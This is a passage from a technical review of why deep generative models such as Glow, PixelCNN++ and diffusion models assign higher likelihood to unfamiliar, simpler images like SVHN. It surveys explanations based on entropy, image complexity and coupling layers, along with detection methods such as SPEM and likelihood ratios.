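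A good model of the ring would give the ball low density, but a single Gaussian fitted to the ring would peak at the ball. The objection therefore does not establish what a deep model does, which might depend on whether its latent density has one peak or several.

In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) replaced the usual Gaussian latent density with a mixture of well-separated peaks, which is not log-concave. Before training, they assigned each training image to a peak by class label or clustering, then trained the model with only that peak as the image's latent density. At test time they used the whole mixture. Their reasoning is partly topological, since a continuous invertible map can't split one connected region into two, so a flow with a single latent peak has to leave some density connecting separate clusters of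 data.

In a two-dimensional toy example, the training data form two clusters and the out-of-distribution points lie between them. A flow with a single peak left a bridge of density across the gap, with an average log-likelihood of −4.87 for the points there and −3.25 for the training distribution. A flow with two peaks gave the points in the gap −40.11. In ten dimensions, the single-peak flow gave the gap a higher likelihood than the clusters.

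Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the second-order analysis with a separate expansion around each peak. The result then depends on an image's squared distance from the nearest cluster's mean, and a digit can be near the average of all clothing without being near the average trouser or the average sneaker. In models trained only on the trouser and sneaker classes of FashionMNIST, the mixture prior lowered MNIST's likelihood below that of the training classes. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST rose from 1,372 to 2,680 for Glow and from 1,648 to 2,822 for a VAE.

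Simpler data at each peak can't fully explain this. A single-peak Glow gave MNIST a value of 1,792 when trained on trousers alone and 1,595 when trained on sneakers alone, both far below the mixture's value. Separating the clusters in latent space seems to push unfamiliar images away from the peaks, and the second-order analysis doesn't explain why.

The method had limited success on CIFAR-10. Even one class was too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi used only one cluster of images from each of two classes. The mixture lowered the likelihood of SVHN, but only to a limited extent for Glow, whose latent vectors for SVHN were still close to those for the training data.

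The mixture-prior result is weaker evidence against the log-concavity claim than it seems. The claim is that a log-concave latent density guarantees the reversal, but a mixture prior tests the converse, whether giving up log-concavity removes the reversal. The Glow model tested also scaled its inputs, so it was not the constant-volume model used in the derivation. A counterexample would be a constant-volume model with a log-concave latent density and no reversal.

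### A little noise on SVHN

Some synthetic images contradict the variance explanation. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) made one dataset of single-colour images, each in a random colour, and another of pure noise. In both, every pixel value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, which is higher than CIFAR-10's. By the variance argument, both should rank below CIFAR-10 and level with each other. But under a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the average log-likelihoods per dimension were −0.25 for the single-colour images, −2.21 for CIFAR-10's test images and −8.22 for the noise. The two synthetic datasets differ only in how their pixels relate to one another, yet one ranked above CIFAR-10 and the other below it.

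*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026), which is mainly about image complexity, includes a test on SVHN. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN the usual higher likelihood. When the researchers added slight Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, their likelihood fell below that of CIFAR-10. Their pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well under CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

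The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, which can't be right. Independent noise adds its own variance to that of the pixels, so the total would have risen to about 0.0566. The reported rise of 0.00004 fits a *standard deviation* of 0.0064, or 1.6 brightness levels out of 255. A separate experiment supports this reading. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also added noise to SVHN, and the AUROC of its Glow models, trained on either CIFAR-10 or CelebA, came close to 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01.

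Lu and colleagues conclude that a second-order expansion around the mean is far too coarse for real data. Their experiment refutes something narrower, as a model with only two dimensions makes clear. Let the model be a Gaussian with mean zero and variances 1 and 0.0001 along its two axes, and suppose it fits its training data perfectly. For data with the same mean and variances $s_1$ and $s_2$, the expected log-density is

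$$\text{constant} - \tfrac12\left(\frac{s_1}{1} + \frac{s_2}{0.0001}\right).$$

Now take unfamiliar data with half the variance along each axis, and then add noise of variance 0.0002 along both.

| Data | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Total variance | Expected log-density, without the constant | Gap to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 | −1.0 | – |
| Unfamiliar | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.50005 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
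| Unfamiliar with noise | 0.5002 | 0.00025 | 0.50045 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The gap falls from +0.5 to about −0.5 while the total variance grows by less than 0.1%. Nearly all of the change in the gap comes from the narrow axis, where the noise has a larger standard deviation than the model.

In an image, the wide axis could be the shared brightness of two neighbouring pixels and the narrow axis the difference between them. Each pixel on its own then has a variance of about 0.5 in the training data and 0.25 in the unfamiliar data, with or without the noise. A formula that uses only those numbers misses the flip. The expansion with full covariances gets it exactly right, because the logarithm of a Gaussian is a quadratic function. Per-pixel variance therefore fails as an explanation, while full covariance may still work. (Strictly, the formula was never meant for the Glow in this test, whose volume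 term varies between images.)

However, when Just and Ghosal fitted the same kind of full-covariance Gaussian to CIFAR-10 in 3,072 dimensions, it gave SVHN far lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 without any added noise. Their average log-likelihoods imply that SVHN's squared distance from the mean, measured relative to CIFAR-10's spread in each direction, is more than a hundred times CIFAR-10's own. Based on the two datasets' covariances, one would therefore expect no paradox. If the expansion describes Glow, then in the directions where SVHN stands out, Glow's log-density must curve much less steeply than CIFAR-10's covariance implies. Neither Nalisnick and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues measured that curvature.

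The same Gaussian is the missing counterexample to the log-concavity claim. A linear map turns its images into standard Gaussian noise and changes volume equally everywhere, so the model is a constant-volume flow with a log-concave latent density, though not a Glow. If Just and Ghosal's numbers hold up, those two properties don't guarantee a reversal, and the derivation implied that they did only because it left out the relations between pixels.

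### The entropy of the unfamiliar data

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the reversal without any expansion. Adding and subtracting $\log q$ inside the expectation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q] - \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p_\theta}\right] = -\mathbb{H}[q] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

The average likelihood of a dataset thus depends on how badly the model fits it and on how spread out the dataset is in itself. For $p^*$ this is the relation behind maximum-likelihood training. Subtracting one from the other, the unfamiliar data have the higher average log-likelihood exactly when

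$$\mathbb{H}[p^*] - \mathbb{H}[q] > \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

Even a perfect model can satisfy this condition, because its divergence from the training distribution is zero and a reversal then needs only an entropy difference larger than $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that SVHN and MNIST, which are visibly simpler, have much lower entropy than CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. That would also explain why the reversal occurs in only one direction and why constant images get very high likelihood.

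A reversal on average does not imply a reversal in most pairs of images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the share of pairs that reverse. If the gap between a random unfamiliar image and a random familiar one has mean $\mu > 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the unfamiliar image has the higher likelihood with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. An average gap of three standard deviations therefore guarantees a reversal in at least 8/9 (about 89%) of pairs.

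Entropy also passes the noise test, at least in the two-dimensional example. Before the noise is added, the unfamiliar data have 0.69 nats less entropy than the training data (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Subtracting the divergence of 0.19 leaves the gap of +0.5. The noise barely changes the variance, but it adds 0.80 nats of entropy because it widens the data in their narrow direction, so the unfamiliar data then have slightly more entropy than the training data.

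The explanation's weakness is that the identity holds for every model and dataset, so no experiment could contradict it. The identity explains the paradox only if the entropies differ by enough. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies, because estimating entropy in thousands of dimensions is an unsolved problem.

Published likelihoods put upper limits on the entropy of each dataset, because no model's average bits per dimension can fall below it. The CIFAR-10 Glow uses 0.33 bits per dimension more on SVHN than a Glow trained on SVHN does, so at least 0.33 of its SVHN figure is divergence. The best diffusion result on CIFAR-10 is 0.63 bits per dimension below the CIFAR-10 Glow's, so at least 0.63 of that Glow's CIFAR-10 figure is also divergence. The gap of 1.075 between the two datasets therefore reflects both entropy and divergence, in unknown proportions.

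The entropy explanation also requires the model to fit its training distribution imperfectly. If images of animals and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of the animal images gives house numbers zero density. The divergence between the house-number distribution and the model is then infinite, and low entropy can't compensate. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and accept that model fit may be part of the problem. Entropy is also a property of a whole distribution, so it can't explain why some CIFAR-10 images rank consistently above others in likelihood.

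### Raising the entropy of test inputs

If low entropy lifts the likelihood of unfamiliar data, raising their entropy should bring it down. In February 2026 Kim and Yoon turned this into a detector. Suppose one adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the unfamiliar data and calls the result $q'$. Dropping the divergence of $q'$, which can't be negative, and applying a standard inequality for the entropy of a sum, they obtain

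$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{q'}[\log p_\theta] \;\ge\; \frac D2\log\!\big(e^{2\mathbb{H}[q]/D}+2\pi e\sigma^2\big)-\mathbb{H}[p^*]-\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_\theta).$$

The right side grows with the noise, so enough of it guarantees the intended order.

A detector doesn't know which inputs are unfamiliar, however, and so can't add noise to those alone. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), uses a second network to decide how much noise each input gets. The steps are:

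1. A ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, turns every training image into a feature vector, with unusually large activations clipped.
2. For a test image, SPEM finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between its features and any stored vector.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4\,(1-\lambda)$, so the less familiar the image looks, the more noise it gets.
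4. The flow computes the log-likelihood of the noisy image, and a low value marks the input as out-of-distribution.

Kim and Yoon tested SPEM with ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks, on ten pairs of datasets. The table gives AUROCs. "Noise only" is a variant that feeds the flow only the noise, scaled by 0.1 instead of 0.4. "Similarity only" uses $\lambda$ as the detection statistic, with no generative model.

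| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.0256 | 0.9915 | 0.9942 | 0.9954 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.0277 | 0.9359 | 0.9460 | 0.9530 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.0163 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.6346 | 0.9830 | 0.9876 | 0.9894 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.8797 | 0.9206 | 0.9440 | 0.9445 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.9967 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
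| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.9950 | 0.9993 | 0.9989 | 0.9990 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.9988 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.5819 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.9786 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

SPEM improves on the plain likelihood for every pair, and by a wide margin where SVHN is the unfamiliar set. But similarity alone does at least as well on nine of the ten pairs and trails by only 0.0003 on the tenth, so the detection comes from the ImageNet classifier. Kim and Yoon don't claim that SPEM beats similarity, and regard the plain likelihood as the fair comparison.

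They take the success of the noise-only variant as evidence that entropy, more than content, governs the likelihood. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the strength of the noise is a direct function of $\lambda$, and a flow that gives lower likelihood to stronger noise will reproduce the ranking by $\lambda$. This does little to explain why an unmodified SVHN image gets high likelihood.

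To show that the flow can contribute to detection, Kim and Yoon replaced $\lambda$ with random numbers that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of only about 0.76. SPEM raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. However, all three pairs in that test had SVHN as the training set, where the likelihood without added noise already reaches an AUROC of at least 0.995.

One of Kim and Yoon's side experiments counts against entropy as the whole explanation. They tested Glow models on out-of-distribution data consisting of pure Gaussian noise, gradually increasing its strength. The model trained on CelebA began to detect the noise at about the same low strength as the one trained on SVHN, and at a lower strength than the one trained on CIFAR-10, even though they put CelebA's entropy close to CIFAR-10's. They attribute the difference to the divergence between the noise and the model,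 which their bound leaves out.

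## Image complexity and local features as explanations

Entropy describes a whole dataset, but the likelihood also ranks single images within one. Complexity is a candidate explanation for both rankings because one can measure it image by image. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image, but no algorithm can compute it. Serrà and colleagues therefore used an upper bound, the size of the image file after lossless compression:

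$$L(x) = \frac{|C(x)|}{D}.$$

Here $|C(x)|$ is the number of bits in the compressed file and $D$ is the number of pixel values, so $L$ is in bits per dimension, like the negative log-likelihood. They claim that the likelihood of an image depends mostly on $L$, and only a little on whether the image resembles the training data.

### Compressed size and likelihood

Serrà and colleagues computed likelihoods for twelve datasets. Under a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, greyscale images with large black backgrounds had some of the highest likelihoods, with an average log-likelihood per dimension of −0.43 for Omniglot, −0.55 for MNIST and −0.83 for FashionMNIST. The average was −1.19 for SVHN, −2.21 for CIFAR-10's own test images, −2.42 for CelebA and −2.51 for traffic signs. Across all images, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size ranged from −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on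 CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor (PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF). For models trained on FashionMNIST, it ranged from −0.75 to −0.78.

These correlations somewhat overstate the relationship, because the twelve datasets include single-colour images and pure noise, which sit at opposite ends of both scales and would produce a strong correlation almost by themselves. PNG file size provides stronger evidence, because it fails in the same way as the models even though PNG compression isn't trained on any data. When larger files are counted as more suspicious, PNG size has an AUROC of 0.077 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the likelihoods of Glow and PixelCNN++ both have 0.083.

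Glow's likelihood and PNG size give different results on other datasets. The likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.609 for traffic signs and 0.621 for CelebA, while PNG size gives 0.356 and 0.414. The trained model usually assigns these images a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images even though they compress better, so the training data do affect the likelihood.

In a controlled experiment, Serrà and colleagues also averaged random noise over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels a side and enlarged the result to the original size. The likelihood rose with every increase in block size. But averaging $k \times k$ independent values also divides their variance by $k^2$, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of complexity from that of contrast. The single-colour images are better evidence because they keep the full variance of the noise and still get the highest likelihood.

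Diffusion models show the same pattern. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects the models' likelihood bound through the terms for low noise levels. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found a 97% correlation between likelihood and an image's information content, measured by PNG size, on a dataset of faces at 256 by 256 pixels. They also built a sampler that starts from a partly noisy image and steers towards high density. It tends to produce blank images from heavy noise, cartoon-like drawings from moderate noise, although the training data contained no cartoons, and blurry pictures from light noise. All of these have higher likelihood than ordinary samples.

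### How coupling layers predict pixels

A correlation with file size does not explain how a network trained on photographs comes to behave like a compressor. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the mechanism inside the coupling layers of RealNVP and Glow. In these flows, a coupling layer shifts one part of the image, $x_a$, by an amount computed from the unchanged part, $x_b$, and then scales it,

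$$x_a \;\mapsto\; \big(x_a + t(x_b)\big)\odot e^{s(x_b)},$$

which contributes $\sum_j s(x_b)_j$ to the volume term. Training therefore pushes $s$ up. But a large $s$ also magnifies whatever is left of $x_a$ after the shift, and a large latent vector has low density under the Gaussian. The layer can afford a large $s$ only where $-t(x_b)$ is close to $x_a$, so it has to predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones.

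The reward for a good prediction follows from a short calculation. Take one pixel that no later layer changes, and let $e = x_a + t$ be the prediction error. With a standard Gaussian latent density, the pixel contributes

$$s - \tfrac12 e^2 e^{2s} - \tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

to the log-likelihood. If the typical (root mean square) error in such places is $r$, the best scale is $e^{s} = 1/r$, and the average contribution is $-\log r$ plus a constant. Halving the typical error thus earns $\log 2$, or exactly one bit per pixel value. In this simplified picture, the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is about what one would expect if house numbers were twice as easy to predict from their surroundings.

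RealNVP can predict hidden pixels without recognising objects. It hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels in almost any picture have similar values. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the outputs of a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST and found that it predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although it had not been trained on digits. The scale $s$ was largest in backgrounds and other patches of one colour. Glow moves neighbouring pixels into different channels and then splits the image by channel, so its layers also predict pixels from their neighbours.

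Even when whole halves of the image are hidden, the layers have another way to predict them. In a network trained on clothing, the first layer predicted the bottom half of a digit poorly from the top half, but the next two layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly. No such network could predict half of a digit from the other half alone, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

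They then interfered with both routes. One change was a masking scheme in which information has to pass through three layers before it can return to the part of the image it came from. With this scheme, FashionMNIST received higher average likelihood than MNIST, while CelebA stayed slightly below SVHN. They also put a narrow bottleneck inside the networks that compute $s$ and $t$, which stops these networks from copying their input to their output. As they narrowed the bottleneck, the likelihood of MNIST fell and that of FashionMNIST stayed the same. The ranking also improved for CelebA, but SVHN still had slightly higher likelihood. These interventions are stronger evidence than the plots because changing the supposed cause changed the effect, at least for the greyscale pair.

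The flows can separate the datasets, since Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained them to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. Ordinary maximum likelihood training has no term that lowers the likelihood of a second dataset. A proposition in the paper shows that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density exists that has the same value at every training image and an arbitrarily high value at the unfamiliar ones. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moves all remaining probability to tiny balls around the unfamiliar images. However, the new density is zero everywhere else, including at the held-out test images. The proposition therefore shows that the training objective alone does not determine the likelihood of unfamiliar images, but it does not show that this likelihood could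 be as arbitrary in a model that also fits the test images well.

### Coarse and fine features

If the likelihood depends mostly on how neighbouring pixels relate, a much simpler model should rank images as Glow does. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) took the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, estimated the distribution of these differences with a histogram, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. The sum had a Spearman correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods. (A Spearman correlation of 1 means that two rankings are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) For small Glows trained only on patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the correlation was above 0.95.

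The training set had little effect on how Glow models ranked images by likelihood. Models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures, produced almost identical rankings, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair. Dauncey and colleagues found a similar, roughly fixed ranking of whole datasets.

In another test, Schirrmeister and colleagues mixed pairs of images using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. They combined the strengths of one image's waves (the amplitudes) with the positions of the other's (the phases). The mixture looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the amplitude image and below 0.05 with that of the phase image.

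Glow has some information about objects, but in a part of the model that contributes little to the total. The version they used works at three scales. After each of the first two it sets aside part of its output as finished latent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and passes on the rest, which ends up as $z_3$. The log-likelihood is a sum of three contributions:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i(x).$$

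Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped latent variables between a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image and ran the flow backwards. Each resulting image showed the object from whichever image had supplied $z_3$. When they held $z_3$ fixed and adjusted $z_1$ and $z_2$ to maximise the likelihood, the fine detail blurred away, leaving only the overall shape.

The contributions of $z_1$ and $z_2$ vary much more between images than that of $z_3$, so they dominate the ranking. The last contribution also depends more on what the model was trained on: between Glows trained on different datasets, $c_3$ had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. Used alone as a detection statistic, $c_3$ raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929. For CIFAR-100 it rose only from 0.517 to 0.600, so even the coarsest features say little about near-OOD images. (Hierarchical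 VAEs allow a similar separation of levels.)

### Where simple images land in latent space

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) point out in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* that coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, because PixelCNN++ has none. To look for a cause that different architectures share, they tested five flows trained on CIFAR-10: Glow, constant-volume Glow, two residual flows and a flow that operates on integers. They made CIFAR-10 images simpler by averaging blocks of pixels, or more complex by adding noise. All five flows gave simpler images a higher latent density. In the four flows with a Gaussian latent space, this means their latent vectors were closer to the origin. In the three flows whose volume term varies between images, that term also rose as complexity fell.

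Osada and colleagues explain this with an inequality,

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{L_A^2}\,\big(1 - P(B)\big) \;\le\; C_1\, e^{C(x)},$$

where $C(x)$ is the compressed size of the image, $B$ is a small ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around its latent vector, $P(B)$ is the probability of that ball, $L_A$ limits how much the flow stretches distances nearby, and $C_1$ is a constant. For a simple image the right side is small. The left side then has to be small as well, either because the ball lies in a dense region or because the flow stretches space strongly, which allows a large volume term.

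The measurements are more convincing than the inequality, which Osada and colleagues derive only for data with a diagonal Gaussian distribution. For other data, they rely on their experiments. Also, in a latent space of 3,072 dimensions, a small ball has a probability very close to zero wherever it lies, so $1 - P(B)$ is practically 1 for every image. The inequality then restricts only the stretching and does not explain why simple images would move towards the origin.

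Their explanation for SVHN is harder to test. Nearly all vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from the origin, and so do the latent vectors of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Osada and colleagues suggest that SVHN's unfamiliarity moves its latent vectors further out, and that its simplicity moves them back to the same distance by coincidence. This is possible, but nobody can observe where the vectors would lie without the effect of simplicity.

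In an ordinary Glow, an image's position in latent space has little to do with its likelihood ranking. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by Glow's likelihood and found a Spearman correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term, but only 0.5880 with the latent term. They suggest that the latent term varies little because most latent vectors lie in that thin shell, while nothing similar limits the volume term. In a constant-volume Glow, the latent term alone determines the ranking, and simple images still rank higher. Complexity therefore affects an ordinary Glow's likelihood through the volume term, but that term doesn't explain why simple images are favoured.

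### Rankings within one dataset

Lu and colleagues made the broadest case for complexity in April 2026. They ranked images within the CIFAR-10 test set, so extreme datasets could not inflate a correlation. Their models included Glow, PixelCNN++, a diffusion model, iGPT (a transformer that predicts an image piece by piece), and I-JEPA and DINOv2, two networks that only turn images into feature vectors.

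Feature networks have no likelihood, so Lu and colleagues constructed a substitute for them. They treated the feature vector $f(x)$ as if it came from a simple distribution $p_0$, such as a Gaussian, and added a volume term:

$$\log \hat p(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \sum_i \log \sigma_i .$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the nonzero singular values of the matrix of derivatives of $f$, which measure how much the network stretches small changes to the image in each direction. For an invertible flow, the formula gives the ordinary likelihood. For other networks, the result need not be a true density, and Lu and colleagues use it only to rank images.

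The rankings agreed surprisingly well. The diffusion model's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with PixelCNN++'s and 0.75 with iGPT's, even though the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10. I-JEPA's ranking agreed less closely, with correlations of 0.46 with the diffusion model's and 0.49 with iGPT's. Lu and colleagues also compared each ranking with two measures of simplicity that don't use a neural network: how small the image's JPEG file is, and how little brightness differs between neighbouring pixels.

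| Model | Correlation with small JPEG size | Correlation with small brightness differences |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

DINOv2 was the exception, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.02 with the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT. Its highest was 0.42, with I-JEPA. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the enlargement of CIFAR-10's tiny images to DINOv2's much higher input resolution. I-JEPA and the diffusion model also received enlarged images but still produced the usual ranking, so enlargement can't be the only reason, and they assume that something specific to DINOv2 also contributes. On ImageNet photographs of eagles, DINOv2 was no longer an exception. The diffusion model, I-JEPA and DINOv2 correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.57 and with JPEG size at 0.51 to 0.66.

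### Training on complex images only

A ranking from simple to complex could reflect the training set, if it contains many simple images. To test this, Lu and colleagues retrained three models on the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex. They also trained each model on only the lowest-density image, which was the same for all three original models. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each new model's ranking of the test images and the original model's ranking. Pairs of numbers are for two widely separated points in training.

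| Model | Untrained | Trained on the lowest-density 10% | Trained on one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Glow | 0.48 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 |

The middle column rules out the idea that models favour simple images because they saw many of them in training. The single-image result is stranger, though perhaps less so than it sounds, because one CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and so gives a model that predicts pixels from their neighbours about a thousand examples. Even from a cluttered image, the model may learn that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and a model that has learned this can easily predict smooth images.

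PixelCNN++ did not reproduce the ranking when trained on one image. Lu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the image's colours and textures, since it gave high density to test images that superficially resembled the training image. This exception means that a deep network trained on a complex image doesn't have to favour simple ones.

For iGPT and PixelCNN++, the preference appears only with training. An untrained Glow already agrees moderately with the trained one, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its architecture. There may be a simpler explanation. Glow's coupling layers usually start out leaving their input unchanged, and a Glow in that state is little more than a Gaussian over pixel values, which gives high density to low-contrast images.

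### A bias of networks or a property of images

Lu and colleagues say they can't explain why the preference arises. It probably arises partly because an individual simple image is more probable than an individual complex one. Suppose that in smooth areas of a photograph the next pixel value is equally likely to be any of 5 values, and in textured areas any of 65. A perfect model then needs $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits for a smooth pixel value and $\log_2 65 \approx 6.0$ for a textured one. A photograph that is three-quarters smooth takes about 3.2 bits per dimension, and one that is three-quarters textured takes about 5.1. The model assigns the smoother photograph a higher likelihood because there are far fewer ways to fill in a smooth area, so each gets a larger share of the probability.

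A good density and a good compressor should roughly agree, because by Shannon's source coding theorem the shortest codes go to the most probable messages. Osada and colleagues cite a precedent from before deep flows, a 2009 proposal by Perkiö and Hyvärinen to estimate an image's complexity by its log-likelihood under independent component analysis, a linear model. Any reasonable density of photographs should therefore rank CIFAR-10 images roughly from simple to complex, so the agreement between Lu and colleagues' models can be explained without a special bias of deep networks.

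The argument doesn't extend to house numbers, because a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give them almost no density, however smooth they are. To give them higher density than CIFAR-10 images, a model has to apply what it learned about smooth areas to pictures of things that weren't in its training data. This requires a bias towards some ways of generalising over others, but the bias need not be specific to deep networks.

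Bergamin and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point, in an appendix about two much simpler models, a Gaussian mixture and probabilistic PCA. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of bell-shaped clusters. Probabilistic PCA is a single Gaussian that fits the data's variance separately along a limited number of main directions and uses one common variance for all the others. When trained on CIFAR-10, both models tended to give higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. Neither showed this reversal when trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. The table gives AUROCs for detecting out-of-distribution data by low likelihood, for these two models and others on the same pairs.

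| Model | Source | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | FashionMNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, 100 components | Bergamin and colleagues | 0.237 | 0.687 |
| Probabilistic PCA, 50 components | Bergamin and colleagues | reversed | 0.973 |
| Gaussian with full covariance | Just and Ghosal | 1.0 | 0.865 |
| Glow, fully connected | Schirrmeister and colleagues | – | 0.81 |
| Glow, convolutional | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 0.088 | 0.15 |
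| PixelCNN++ | Bergamin and colleagues | 0.155–0.157 | 0.076–0.105 |

On FashionMNIST, the architecture seems to determine whether the likelihoods reverse. They reverse only in the convolutional models, and replacing Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers is enough to remove the reversal. The fully connected model also fits the data much worse (4.8 bits per dimension, against 2.9), so perhaps any model good enough to exploit neighbouring pixels would show the reversal here. Kirichenko and colleagues' bottleneck is evidence against this, since it lowered MNIST's likelihood without lowering FashionMNIST's.

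A model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10 without being deep or convolutional. Bergamin and colleagues caution that the mixture model and probabilistic PCA are very poor models of CIFAR-10, which may be why they show this reversal. A poor model can reverse for a different reason than Glow does, such as the low contrast of SVHN, so the result doesn't explain Glow's reversal. But it does show that a reversal on this pair isn't by itself evidence of a problem specific to deep networks.

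Probabilistic PCA is also a Gaussian model, but it has fewer free variances than the full-covariance Gaussian. A full covariance matrix gives each direction in which CIFAR-10 barely varies its own small variance, so SVHN's departures in those directions greatly lower its likelihood. Probabilistic PCA replaces all the small variances with their average, which is probably too coarse to capture those departures, so SVHN's lower overall variation determines the result. If this is right, simpler images receive higher likelihood when a model is too coarse in the directions where the unfamiliar images stand out. Lu and colleagues tested no shallow density models, so it remains open whether a full-covariance Gaussian, which rejects SVHN, would still rank CIFAR-10's own images from simple to complex.

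## Comparing two likelihoods

If smoothness and local detail account for most of an image's likelihood, and do so in much the same way whatever the training set, then a second model should contain the same contribution. Subtracting its log-likelihood would cancel it:

$$T(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_0(x).$$

Here $p_0$ is the second density, and a low value of $T$ marks the input as out-of-distribution. If both models assign 2.3 bits to a pixel value in a smooth area, the two terms cancel there, so a plain background no longer raises the score of a house-number image. $T$ then depends only on the places where the first model predicts the image better or worse than the second.

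The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives another reason to take a ratio. If the unfamiliar data had a known density $q$, no detector with the same false-alarm rate would catch more of them than a threshold on $p^*(x)/q(x)$. The second density stands in for $q$, so choosing it means guessing what unfamiliar data look like. Bishop's rule, which thresholds the likelihood alone, is the same test with a constant $q$. This amounts to guessing that all unfamiliar images are uniform noise, and noise is what the rule catches most easily.

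### Background models trained on corrupted data

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an input into a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, such as the object in a photograph. They assume that the two are independent, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. Their second model has the same architecture as the first but learns from corrupted copies of the training data, in which each pixel value has a probability $\mu$ of changing to a random one. The corruption destroys shapes and leaves the general statistics of the background. If both models predict the background equally well, only the semantic part survives the subtraction:

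$$T(x) \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_0(x_S).$$

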